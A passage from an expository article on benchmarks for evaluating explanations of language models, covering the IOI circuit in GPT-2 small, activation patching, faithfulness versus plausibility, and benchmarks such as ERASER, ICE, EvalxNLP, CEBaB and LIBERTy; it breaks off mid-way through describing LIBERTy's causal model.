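# Benchmarks for evaluating explanations of large language models

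## What an explanation of a language model is and how tests of it are sorted

An explanation of a language model describes, in terms a person can follow, why the model produces its outputs. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods, distinguishes this from the study of what information a model contains. An explanation concerns the information the model uses. For example, a translation model may contain information about grammar that it doesn't use when it translates.

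People want explanations of a model so they can find and fix its errors and decide how far to rely on it. But a wrong explanation can do harm. Lyu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and others trained a model to put very little attention weight on "he" and "she" while still using gender in its predictions. Anyone who took the attention weights as an explanation would have judged the model free of bias.

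Benchmarks for explanations are meant to detect cases like this. A benchmark fixes a set of inputs, one or more models and a scoring rule, so that researchers can compare their explanations under the same conditions. The benchmark's reference is whatever the scoring rule treats as the right answer. Two properties are enough to classify any such benchmark. *Granularity* is the unit an explanation is about, from a single word of the input to the behaviour of the whole model. *Evaluation type* is what the benchmark checks the explanation against.

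### The parts of a transformer

Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. These vectors then pass through a series of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 117 million parameters that much of this research still uses, has 12 layers. Each layer takes the current vector at each token position as input and adds its output to it. This running vector is called the *residual stream*.

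Each layer contains *attention heads* (12 per layer in GPT-2 small) and a *multilayer perceptron*, or MLP. Attention heads move information between positions. A head compares a "query" vector at one position with "key" vectors at that position and the earlier ones, turns the matches into weights, and adds up "value" vectors in proportion to those weights. A head "attends to" a word when it gives that word's position a large weight. The MLP processes each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one number for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's *logit*. A higher logit means a more probable next token. Any internal value the model computes along the way is an *activation*.

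### One completion at seven granularities

Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", GPT-2 small usually continues with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) introduced this task, called indirect object identification (IOI), in *Interpretability in the Wild*. The sentence names two people and repeats one as the giver (the subject), and the model should supply the other (the indirect object). The task suits research because the answer is a single token and because, as *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) points out, the experimenter can vary names, places and objects in a controlled way.

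How well GPT-2 small does depends on the scoring. Over 100,000 examples, Wang and colleagues found that it gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, by 3.56 on average, but the right name's probability averaged only 49%. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) took the model's most probable token as its answer in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, and it scored 92%. *Reading Task Failure* reports a run in which the same model scored 79.7%.

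The table below shows how an explanation of "Mary" might look at each granularity. The rows on components and causal variables summarize findings by Wang and colleagues, and the other rows are illustrations.

| Granularity | Why the model outputs "Mary" |
|---|---|
| Input words | "Mary" and the two occurrences of "John" matter most; "store" and "apple" hardly matter. |
| Concept | The output depends on who the giver is. Make Mary the giver and it becomes "John". |
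| Written text | "John is giving the apple away, so the person receiving it must be Mary." |
| Model component | Certain attention heads detect the repeated name, steer later heads away from it, and copy the other name to the output. |
| Causal variable | Part of the internal state holds the position of the repeated name, and later steps depend on it. |
| Feature | One direction in the residual stream becomes active at the second "John" and marks a name as repeated. |
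| Whole-model behaviour | Of two names, the model outputs the one that occurs only once. |

An explanation by input words is usually a list of importance scores, one per token. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a doctoral thesis (Sun, 2026), also describes methods that score pairs of tokens or pairs of phrases. In this prompt, "John" matters because it occurs twice. Separate scores for the two occurrences cannot express that, so pairs fit better.

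Lyu and colleagues distinguish the unit of an explanation from its form. Written text, unlike the other items on the list, is strictly a form, since a paragraph can be about words, concepts or attention heads. It still needs its own category because the usual tests are hard to apply to it. An experimenter can delete highlighted words from an input and watch the output, but, as Sun notes, cannot do that with a free-text explanation. Text is also easy to believe. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the IOI mechanism. The account is fluent and describes the main classes of head in the right order, but it credits the discovery to Anthropic instead of Wang and colleagues, who did the work at Redwood Research and UC Berkeley.

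The account by components is the most detailed available for this task. Wang and colleagues proposed a *circuit* of 26 attention heads in seven classes. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a task. This one has three main steps. At the second "John", Duplicate Token Heads attend to the first "John" and record its position. At the end of the prompt, S-Inhibition Heads use this information to change the queries of the Name Mover Heads, so that these attend less to either "John". The Name Mover Heads attend to the remaining name and copy it. In a separate test of copying, the name fed to a Name Mover Head was among its top five output tokens in over 95% of samples, compared with under 20% for an average head.

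A *causal variable* is a quantity in a proposed algorithm that researchers match to part of a model's internal state. Wang and colleagues found two candidates in the output of the S-Inhibition Heads: the identity of the repeated name and the position of its first occurrence. Position had the greater effect. A *feature* is a direction or other unit in the model's internal vectors that researchers take to represent one property. Features often come from a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that learns to represent each vector with a few active features out of many.

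Statements about behaviour are the easiest to test. If the model picks the name that appears only once, mentioning Mary a second time should make it choose the wrong name more often. Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the clause that describes the giving. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned the giver instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the added length did not cause the increase.

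Explanations also differ in scope. A *local* explanation covers a single input or its near neighbours, while a *global* one covers the model's behaviour over a distribution of inputs. Highlighted words are normally local explanations. The IOI circuit is a global explanation, but only over sentences from the 15 templates used to build the dataset. On the sentences with an extra "Mary", the S-Inhibition Heads also attended to the second mention of Mary, which the original analysis did not cover.

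### Counterfactual inputs, ablation and activation patching

To find which heads mattered, Wang and colleagues had to interfere with the model. Most such experiments start from a *counterfactual input*, a copy of the prompt with something deliberately changed. The change determines what the experiment can detect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with variants of an IOI sentence. Changing the giver in the apple prompt from John to Mary changes both the right answer and its position in the sentence. If the two names are swapped everywhere, the answer becomes "John" but is still the first name in the sentence, so the experiment can no longer find the parts of the model that track position. If the giver is a third person, Alice, no name repeats.

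*Ablation* removes a component's contribution. The crude version sets the component's output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the model may depend on the component's usual output. Wang and colleagues therefore used the average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This average keeps information that is the same across the sentences, such as the fact that a name stands at a given position, but removes information about which name it is.

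*Activation patching*, also called an interchange intervention, is more selective: it replaces an internal value with the value the model computes on another input. *PatchLens* (2026) describes it as two prompts and three runs. For the apple prompt the procedure goes like this:

1. Run the model on the variant in which Mary is the giver, and save the activations. The expected output is "John".
2. Run it on the original prompt and note the logits of "Mary" and "John".
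3. Run the original again, overwriting one activation (say, the output of one head at the last position) with the value saved in step 1.

If the third run shifts towards "John", the activation carries some of the information that separates the two prompts. Researchers then repeat the procedure across layers, positions and heads.

The result depends on which prompt supplies the saved values. In Heimersheim and Nanda's terms, *denoising* puts values from the clean prompt into a run on the corrupted prompt, to test whether they are enough to restore the behaviour. *Noising* puts corrupted values into the clean run, to test whether the original values were necessary. The two tests can disagree. If a component C works only when A and B are both intact, restoring A alone has no effect because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour. If either A or B is enough, restoring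 A brings the behaviour back, and corrupting A appears to do no harm. GPT-2 small contains an example of the second case. When Wang and colleagues ablated all the Name Mover Heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they named Backup Name Mover Heads, did the copying instead.

This kind of redundancy also makes it harder to check a finished circuit. Wang and colleagues compared the full model *M* with the circuit *C*, run with everything outside it ablated, on *F*, the average logit difference between the right and the wrong name. They measured |*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)| = 0.46 against *F*(*M*) = 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. They called this faithfulness, using the word more narrowly than usual. But a smaller circuit without the backup heads and some others did about as well on this measure, so they added a test of completeness.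 Removing the same set of heads *K* from both the circuit and the model should leave the two performing alike, with |*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)| small. The difference was small for random sets and for whole classes of heads, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as *F*(*M*) itself. The 26 heads therefore account for most of the model's performance on these sentences, but the circuit still leaves out something in the model.

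### Plausibility and faithfulness

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished plausibility from faithfulness, a distinction most later work uses. *Plausibility* is how convincing an explanation is to people, or how well it matches the reasons people give. *Faithfulness* is how accurately the explanation reflects what the model computed to reach its output.

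Suppose a very simple model always outputs the first name in the sentence. On the apple prompt, it outputs "Mary", which is correct. Nearly everyone would accept the explanation that John is the giver, so Mary must be the receiver, but this is false of the model. The true explanation, that "Mary" comes first, sounds like a mistake. Both explanations fit the correct output, but a counterfactual input can distinguish them. If the sentence begins with "When John and Mary" instead, the model outputs "John", even though John is still the giver.

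Lyu and colleagues use two extreme cases to show how faithfulness differs from plausibility. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but useless to any reader. Copying the reasons people give for their own answers would produce a perfectly plausible explanation that has nothing to do with the model. An explanation that looks odd may therefore mean either that the method failed or that the model really works in an odd way.

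The difference matters outside research. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive but unfaithful explanation of it, and they call this possibly the worst case. Any explanation simplifies, so a determined critic can always find an input on which it is wrong. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore argue for measuring faithfulness by degrees, for particular models, tasks and kinds of input.

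### Five evaluation types

Faithfulness is hard to measure because nobody normally knows the true reason for a model's output. Sun's thesis, submitted in July 2026, still describes it as something researchers can measure only through proxies, each with its own assumptions. Researchers get around this problem in three basic ways: they ask people, intervene on the input or the model, or build a model whose reason is known in advance. Two further tests measure what an explanation lets someone do rather than whether it matches the model's mechanism.

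*Human agreement* compares an explanation with human judgement, for instance with the words that annotators marked as evidence. It can show that an explanation is plausible, but not that the model used those reasons. Jacovi and Goldberg would exclude human judgement from faithfulness tests. They would also exclude human labels of the correct answer, since a good method should explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.

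*Intervention* changes the words or internal parts that an explanation picks out and checks whether the output changes as expected. It can show that those words or parts affect the output on the inputs tested, but not that the explanation is complete, as the backup heads show. Deleting words may also leave nonsense, which can itself affect the output. Lyu and colleagues cite an experiment on image classifiers by Hooker and others, who removed the supposedly most important parts of the images and then retrained the classifiers on what was left. Accuracy was still decent with 90% of the input features gone. Part of the drop in earlier tests without retraining may therefore have occurred because the damaged images were unlike those the classifiers were trained on. Retraining does not fully solve the problem, because it produces a different model from the one being explained.

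*Recovery of a known answer* tests an explanation method on a model whose reason for its predictions the experimenter has arranged in advance. Lyu and colleagues describe an example with film reviews. The experimenter labels the reviews positive or negative at random, then changes every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. Any model that predicts the labels better than chance must be using the articles, so a good explanation method should point to them. Such a test can show that a method finds the kind of mechanism the experimenter built, but not that it will work as well on ordinary models, whose mechanisms are less tidy.

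In tests of *prediction of behaviour*, a person or another model receives the explanation and must predict the original model's answers to other inputs. An explanation's *simulatability* is how well it supports these predictions. The test can show that an explanation carries information about the model's answers, but not that the process it describes took place. If the predictor must instead predict the answer to the same input that the explanation accompanies, the explanation can give the answer away or even consist of nothing else. Human predictors may also fall back on the answer they think is correct.

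Tests of *usefulness in a task* measure whether people or automated systems do a task, such as spotting a model's errors, better with the explanation than without it. They can show that an explanation has practical value, but not that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the model reached its answers.

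To judge faithfulness, Lyu and colleagues favour testing whether an explanation recovers a known answer and whether it helps predict the model's behaviour. They also favour simple sanity checks, such as whether an explanation changes when someone scrambles the model's weights. They advise using more than one test because most tests check only a necessary condition for faithfulness, so an unfaithful explanation can pass.

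### What a benchmark scores

Tests also differ in what they score. Some score a single explanation, as when Wang and colleagues reported that their 26 heads accounted for 87% of GPT-2 small's performance. More often, tests score a method, a procedure that produces explanations for many inputs or models. Mueller and colleagues deliberately moved from comparing individual circuits to comparing the methods that find them. A method's score needs to be compared with a *random baseline*, the score that a random or uninformative explanation would get, because a good score may otherwise just mean that the test is easy.

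Some benchmarks score the metrics themselves. This is useful because metrics with the same stated purpose can give contradictory results. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison by Chan and others of two measures of faithfulness for highlighted words. One measures the share of important words that must be removed before the model changes its decision, and the other measures how well the highlighted words support the prediction on their own. Explanations that scored best on the first could score worst on the second. Similarly, Sun found that training a model to do better on one faithfulness metric for written reasoning did not reliably improve its results on others.

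To test a metric, researchers need explanations whose quality they already know. They can easily make bad ones by generating them at random, but good ones are harder to get. Lyu and colleagues observe that studies have usually produced the good ones with their own proposed method or a popular existing one, which assumes much of what the test was supposed to find out.

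## Highlighted input words in ERASER and its successors

*ERASER* (Evaluating Rationales And Simple English Reasoning; DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) is a benchmark for highlights, the words or sentences that an explanation picks out of the input. Before it, researchers tested their methods on different datasets with different measures, which made the results hard to compare. ERASER put seven datasets into one format, and its measures became standard. Every item has a text, a correct label and a *rationale*, the part of the text that a person marked as evidence for that label.

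| Dataset | What the model decides | Average length (tokens) | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | Whether a medical trial found that a treatment raised, lowered or did not change an outcome | 4,761 | not measured |
| BoolQ | The answer to a yes/no question about a Wikipedia article | 3,583 | 0.62 |
| Movie Reviews | Whether a review is positive or negative | 774 | 0.71 |
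| FEVER | Whether sources support or refute a claim | 327 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | Whether a proposed answer to a question about a passage is true | 303 | 0.73 |
| CoS-E | The answer to a multiple-choice question about everyday knowledge | 28 | 0.62 |
| e-SNLI | Whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 16 | 0.74 |

Cohen's κ measures how much annotators agree beyond chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement. The values are based on 9,807 items for e-SNLI but only 24 documents for FEVER.

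Annotators marked whole sentences in most of the datasets, phrases in Movie Reviews and single words in e-SNLI. People often stop once they have marked enough to justify the label, so a method can lose points for highlighting good evidence that the annotator left unmarked. DeYoung and colleagues therefore had annotators mark all the evidence for parts of Evidence Inference, BoolQ and Movie Reviews, with doctors marking the medical trials in Evidence Inference.

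Researchers also use e-SNLI on its own as a source of human rationales. It has more than half a million sentence pairs, each with a premise and a hypothesis. Annotators had to highlight at least one word of the premise if the hypothesis followed from it, and at least one word in each sentence if the two sentences contradicted each other. If neither was the case, they could highlight words only in the hypothesis. HateXplain also provides human rationales. It consists of 20,000 posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, which annotators classed as hate speech, offensive or normal.

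The annotation rules for e-SNLI show why human rationales are a doubtful reference for faithfulness. They require the rationale for a contradiction to include part of the premise. But Lyu and colleagues cite work showing that models perform fairly well on this kind of dataset when they see only the hypothesis. An accurate explanation of such a model would leave out the premise and so score lower.

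### Scores for agreement with people

ERASER has three agreement scores. *Intersection over union* (IOU) is the number of words a highlighted passage and a human rationale share, divided by the number that appear in either. A passage counts as a match if its IOU is above 0.5. *IOU F1* combines precision (the share of highlighted passages that match) and recall (the share of human rationales that the method found). *Token F1* does the same for individual words, without a threshold.

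The third score, the area under the precision-recall curve (*AUPRC*), suits methods that score every word. It is high when the words people marked rank near the top. A random ranking gets an AUPRC roughly equal to the share of words people marked, so AUPRC values from different datasets are not comparable. In DeYoung and colleagues' results, random scores got an AUPRC of 0.014 on the long medical articles and 0.594 on the short questions of CoS-E, where they beat two of the three real methods.

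### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

To test faithfulness, ERASER deletes words and runs the model again. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability that the model gives, on input *x*, to the class it predicted for the full text, and let *r* be the highlighted words. Then:

- comprehensiveness = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* without *r*)
- sufficiency = *p*(*x*) − *p*(*r* alone)

A good highlight has high comprehensiveness, because removing the highlighted words makes the model much less confident in its prediction. It also has low sufficiency, because confidence falls only slightly when the model sees those words alone. The name "sufficiency" is confusing, since a lower score means a more sufficient highlight. Either score can be negative if the model becomes more confident after the deletion.

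Both formulas require a fixed set of words. For methods that score every word, one option is to take the highest-scoring words, as many as people marked on average in that dataset. DeYoung and colleagues also repeated the test with the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and averaged the results.

This invented example shows how a highlight can closely match an annotator's and still fail. A model classifies the review "This is a truly moving and funny film, 9/10" as positive with probability 0.96. An annotator marked "truly moving and funny", and an explanation method highlights "moving and funny". The two share three words out of four, so the IOU is 0.75, which counts as a match. Precision is 1 and recall is 0.75, so token F1 is 0.86.

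With "moving and funny" deleted, the model still classifies the review as positive with probability 0.94, so comprehensiveness is only 0.02. With only "moving and funny" kept, the probability is 0.58, so sufficiency is a poor 0.38. The model has learned to rely on the rating, "9/10". Highlighting "9/10" would give a token F1 of zero, but deleting it lowers the probability to 0.60 (comprehensiveness 0.36), and keeping only "9/10" gives 0.95 (sufficiency 0.01).

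The example needs both tests because deletion alone cannot distinguish words the model doesn't use from words whose role other words can fill when they are deleted. Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small have similar backups, which are other heads that take over when they are removed. In the example, the adjectives have no such backup role, since the model gives its prediction a low probability when the adjectives are the only input.

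### What ERASER found

DeYoung and colleagues tested three ways of scoring words. The first used the model's attention weights. The second used gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in a word's vector. The third, LIME, runs the model on many altered copies of the text and fits a simple model to the results. The tested models combined BERT, an early transformer, with an older type of network that reads text in order. For the two datasets with the longest texts, the researchers replaced BERT with simpler word vectors.

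The results on MultiRC are typical:

| Method | AUPRC (higher is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.244 | 0.036 | 0.052 |
| Gradient | 0.224 | 0.077 | 0.064 |
| LIME | 0.208 | 0.213 | −0.079 |
| Random scores | 0.186 | 0.029 | 0.081 |

Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets. LIME had the best comprehensiveness on six and the best sufficiency on six. Attention often did little better than random on these deletion tests, and on e-SNLI its sufficiency was worse than random (0.583 against 0.487). But LIME had an advantage because it computes its scores by altering the text and measuring how the output changes, which is close to what the tests do.

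DeYoung and colleagues also tried models that first select a passage and then predict from that passage alone. They considered these models faithful by construction and scored only how closely their selections matched people's. A pipeline of two BERT models reached a token F1 of 0.81 on this comparison for FEVER, but only 0.13 for BoolQ.

### The objection to deletion

Deleting "moving and funny" from the example review leaves "This is a truly film, 9/10". Training data contains little text like this, so the broken sentence may itself lower the model's confidence. Researchers call this the *out-of-distribution* problem. When highlights are short, it is more serious for sufficiency than for comprehensiveness, because the sufficiency test deletes most of the text.

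One response is to train the model on damaged inputs, as Hooker and others did when they retrained their image classifiers. F-Fidelity (Zheng and others, 2025) fine-tunes the model on altered inputs. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) object that fine-tuning, like retraining, means testing a changed model. They also object that it takes hours for each configuration.

### ICE: two interventions and a random baseline

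Basu and Chakraborty vary the intervention without changing the model. Their method, Intervention-Consistent Explanation, keeps the 20% of tokens that an explanation scores highest. *Deletion* removes the rest, while *retrieval infill* replaces them with tokens from other texts in the dataset, after filtering out tokens that give away a label. Infill preserves the text's length but little of its grammar. In their example, "a gorgeous witty seductive movie" becomes "gorgeous a seductive an". Agreement between the two interventions is informative because they damage the text differently, but infill doesn't remove the original objection.

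The score is the share of the model's signal that survives:

(*p*(altered text) − *p*(empty text)) / (*p*(*x*) − *p*(empty text))

In the example, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.78 on the full text and 0.50 on an empty one. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, it gives 0.72, so the score is (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50) = 0.79. Since this number means little by itself, Basu and Chakraborty repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same size. The *win rate* is the share of random sets that the explanation beats, so beating 46 of 50 gives a win rate of 92%. With infill, the same two words have a score of 0.39 and a win rate of 68%. Basu and Chakraborty call win rates above 60% faithful and those below 50% anti-faithful.

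They applied this to attention and gradient scores for seven models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, including versions of Llama, Qwen and Mistral. The English datasets were SST-2 (short sentences from film reviews), IMDB (long reviews), e-SNLI and AG News (news topics). The choice of intervention sometimes reversed the result. For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, attention won 86.4% of comparisons under deletion but 42.6% under infill. For Qwen 2.5 on the same dataset, the choice made little difference (77.3% and 77.5%).

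The 44-point gap is an extreme case. On short texts, the median gap was 1.7 points. For attention, changing the intervention moved only five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset across a 55% threshold. On IMDB, infill usually gave the higher win rate, probably because deleting four-fifths of a long review damages it badly.

Some highlights also did worse than random ones. With deletion, 18 of 56 configurations had a win rate below 50%, and 14 of these used gradients. On one short review, the gradient for Llama 3.1 put the most weight on "a" and ignored "gorgeous", "witty" and "seductive"; it scored no better than any random set. The count of 18 somewhat overstates the problem, because nine of these configurations had win rates between 45% and 50%, and ties count as losses. On a very short text, a random set can easily contain the same words as the highlight, so even a random explanation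 would average less than 50%.

Attention beat gradients in 25 of ICE's 28 comparisons with deletion. ICE keeps the highlighted words and alters the others, so its score is a form of sufficiency. Attention had also beaten gradients on sufficiency in five of ERASER's seven datasets, although gradients had better comprehensiveness on all seven. Whether attention or gradients score better therefore depends partly on whether the test keeps the highlighted words or removes them.

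Basu and Chakraborty also tested whether highlights that people would choose are more faithful. On e-SNLI, they measured the correlation between each highlight's overlap with the human rationale and its win rate, for GPT-2, DeepSeek and Mistral. Every correlation was within 0.033 of zero. Each test had 351 to 493 examples, enough to reliably detect a correlation of 0.14 or more, so a weaker relationship remains possible. The GPT-2 result is not very surprising, because in a separate test with three different prompts the model got 31% to 34% of e-SNLI labels right, about what guessing among three labels would give. There is little reason to expect a model that cannot do the task to rely on the words that people mark as evidence. The finding would be more convincing with stronger models and a second dataset.

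Win rates also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across five prompts for SST-2, the win rate of attention on GPT-2 ranged from 43% to 73%. A win rate therefore applies to a particular combination of model, prompt, dataset and intervention, and can't be assumed to hold for another.

The strongest evidence for using a random baseline comes from a related test on steps of written reasoning instead of words. Basu and Chakraborty compared win rates with raw ERASER scores, counting a comprehensiveness above 0.5 as favourable. The verdicts differed in 53 cases, and in 49 of these only the raw score was favourable. For a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on questions about everyday knowledge, raw comprehensiveness was 0.95 but the win rate was 19%. Removing almost anything from the reasoning changed the answer, so the high raw score was weak evidence that the steps selected by the explanation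 mattered more than others.

### Soft deletion and EvalxNLP

Another reply to the out-of-distribution objection is to mask each word partially, by an amount that depends on its score. *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (Zhao and Aletras, 2023) proposed *Soft-NS* for sufficiency and *Soft-NC* for comprehensiveness. Both randomly set some of the numbers in each word's vector to zero. Soft-NS keeps more of the vector for words with higher scores, while Soft-NC keeps less. Both measure the result relative to the effect of blanking the whole input. Because every word's score affects the result, there is no need to choose how many top words to test. *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) applied the two measures to text-generating models such as GPT-2 and OPT.

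Soft measures are now available in general software. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) presents a Python toolkit that runs eight explanation methods on text classifiers and scores them for faithfulness, plausibility and simplicity. It uses soft comprehensiveness and sufficiency because, Dhaini and colleagues argue, removing words completely gives inaccurate results. The plausibility scores are the three from ERASER, and the built-in datasets are Movie Reviews, HateXplain and e-SNLI. The toolkit can also use a language model to put the importance scores into plain sentences, without adding reasons of its own.

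Dhaini and colleagues demonstrated the toolkit on Movie Reviews with a multilingual classifier, XLM-RoBERTa. SHAP, which estimates a word's average contribution across different subsets of the other words, agreed best with people on all three scores, but its lead was small (a token F1 of 0.316, against 0.293 to 0.297 for the rest). No method was clearly the most faithful. Plain gradients had the best soft sufficiency and the best soft comprehensiveness (0.251, against 0.095 for DeepLIFT, a relative of the gradient methods). DeepLIFT led only on a measure that drops the top-scoring words, where plain gradients came last. The table therefore doesn't support Dhaini and colleagues' claim that DeepLIFT was the most faithful overall, especially on the soft measures. It also has no random baseline, so it isn't clear how much any of these differences mean.

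### π-Soft-NC: fixing how much of the text survives

A bias in the soft measures may explain part of this. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (Huang and Chan, 2026) describes it for a version in which a word's score is the probability that its whole vector is kept. A method that gives most words high scores then keeps more of the text than one that gives high scores to a few. On IMDB reviews with Llama 3.1, the expected number of words kept ranged from 8 for one method to 80 for random scores. Random scores got 0.132 on Soft-NS, ahead of every method in the comparison except Huang and Chan's own.

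The EvalxNLP results fit this pattern. The two methods with the least concentrated scores, plain gradients and a variant of SHAP, also had the two highest soft comprehensiveness values, perhaps only because they removed more of the text.

Huang and Chan's repair is to fix the expected share of surviving words at a chosen value π. They raise every score *s*ᵢ to a power α, chosen so that the average over the *m* words of the text comes out right:

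(1/*m*) Σ *s*ᵢ^α = π

Suppose a method gives four words the scores 0.81, 0.09, 0.09 and 0.01. The average is 0.25, so one word survives on average. If π is 0.4, raising the scores to the power α = ½ gives 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1, which average 0.4 and keep the words in the same order. If another method's scores already average 0.4, they stay the same. For π-Soft-NS, words survive with these new probabilities. For π-Soft-NC, the probabilities are reversed, so high-scoring words tend to disappear. Huang and Chan repeat this for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

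Huang and Chan tested Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Mistral (7 billion) on three classification datasets and two text-generation datasets. On π-Soft-NS, random scores now came last on average for both models, as they should, and no method clearly led. On π-Soft-NC, their new method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with attention, had the best average for both models.

Grad-ELLM's first place depends on BoolQ, and it drops to fourth when that dataset is left out. π-Soft-NC values can exceed 1, and for one of the two models they ran from about 1.6 to 2.4 on BoolQ but stayed below 1 on every other dataset, so BoolQ dominates the average. Random scores also still beat some established methods on π-Soft-NC, namely attention on one model and plain gradients on the other. Huang and Chan add that methods outperform random scores only when more than about half the words are kept. They don't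 know whether this is because the models need the surrounding words as context or because the methods rank the top words in the wrong order.

The repair makes the comparison fairer but does not solve the out-of-distribution problem. Each random draw in Huang and Chan's version removes some words completely and leaves the rest intact, so the model still receives text with missing words. Huang and Chan acknowledge that such inputs may differ from natural text.

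### Comparing single words with longer passages

The amount of text also matters when explanations come in different units. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. In a fact-checking example, the top phrase pair might link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. Deleting that pair removes ten words, while deleting the top single word removes one, so the phrases would look far more important just because they are longer.

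Sun and colleagues let the phrases set the number. If the top *k* phrase pairs for a text *x* contain θ different words, the other explanations must also contribute θ words:

θ(*x*, *k*) = number of different words in the top *k* phrase pairs

In the example, the method for single words would delete its ten highest-scoring words, and the method for word pairs would go down its list until it had covered ten. The number is worked out afresh for every text and every *k*. A random baseline deletes the same number of words on average. (Benchmarks for circuits match by size for a similar reason.)

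With this correction, single words did best on comprehensiveness and phrase pairs did best on sufficiency. Phrase pairs also agreed better with human annotations than single words. The models were BERT and BART, both small by current standards, and the datasets were SNLI and FEVER. Matching the number of words doesn't make the test fully equal, because ten words from two phrases read more like normal text than ten scattered words. This may partly explain why phrases did better on sufficiency.

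A more recent study in the thesis didn't delete words, but tested whether highlights pointed to the document a model was known to have used. Sun gave five models short documents that contradicted what the models had learned in training, sometimes two documents with different answers, and could tell from a model's answer which document it had used. Widely used methods such as gradients were poor at identifying that document. All four methods in the study were also sensitive to the length of the text and the position of the relevant passage. Sun concludes that even highlights with high faithfulness scores do not necessarily show which part of the context a model used.

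## The effects of concepts on predictions in CEBaB and LIBERTy

Highlights explain a prediction word by word, but people often ask about a property of the whole text. A recruiter who screens CVs with a model might want to know how much an applicant's gender affects the ratings. Gender may show in a first name, a pronoun and the name of a sports club, so no single word stands for it. A *concept-based explanation* gives a score to the concept itself. (A concept here is a property of the text, unlike a causal variable, which is internal to the model.)

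To find a concept's true effect on a prediction, an experimenter can compare the model's predictions for a text and for a counterfactual version in which the concept is changed. Producing the counterfactual version is the hard part. CEBaB uses versions written by people, while LIBERTy generates them from an explicit causal model. The explanation methods that work best differ between the two benchmarks.

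### CEBaB: reviews edited by people

*CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022) started with 2,299 restaurant reviews from the website OpenTable. Crowdworkers edited them to make one of four concepts (food, service, ambiance or noise) positive, negative or absent, while keeping everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Excellent lobster and decor, and friendly waiter". With the edits, the dataset has 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers checked the concepts in each text, and five gave it a rating from one to five stars. For 99% of the edits, most checkers agreed that the concept had changed as intended.

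The models being explained predict a review's star rating. Explanations are compared with the change in a model's output between the two versions of a review, whether or not that change is sensible. For example, changing the service from negative to positive raised people's ratings by 0.98 stars on average, but raised a BERT classifier's ratings by 1.42. A faithful explanation of BERT should therefore give an effect of 1.42 stars.

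Abraham and colleagues compared six published methods with a simple baseline called *Approx*. To estimate how the model would rate a review if the service were better, Approx finds another real review with the desired concept values and uses the model's output for that one. Only two of the six methods matched or beat Approx on any of the three error measures. The comparison was somewhat unequal, because Approx used predicted labels for all four concepts and information about which change to estimate, while several of the other methods had neither.

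Approx is a *matching* method, which means it uses an existing text in place of the counterfactual. In *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals*, Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023) instead tried *generation*, with ChatGPT editing the review. They explained three small classifiers and two Llama 2 models. ChatGPT's edits had an average error of 0.30 with examples in the prompt and 0.32 without, where 0 is perfect. Matching methods had errors of 0.52 to 0.70, and picking a review at random from those with the new concept value gave 0.66. Averaging over ten texts instead of one helped every method, but generation still had much lower error.

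### How LIBERTy generates a counterfactual

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) object that CEBaB's reviews are short, that its four concepts have only simple relationships, and that its human edits only approximate what the original reviewer would have written. For their benchmark, *LIBERTy*, they therefore built datasets in which they control the whole process that produces a text.

The process starts with a *structural causal model*, a set of equations that compute each concept from the concepts that influence it and a random noise term. In the CV dataset, gender, race and age influence education, and education influences work experience, certificates, volunteering and socioeconomic status. Each concept has a numerical code. Education runs from 0 (high school) to 3 (doctorate), and its equation is:

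education = round(0.4 × (race + age + gender) + noise), kept between 0 and 3

For an invented applicant, the procedure goes like this:

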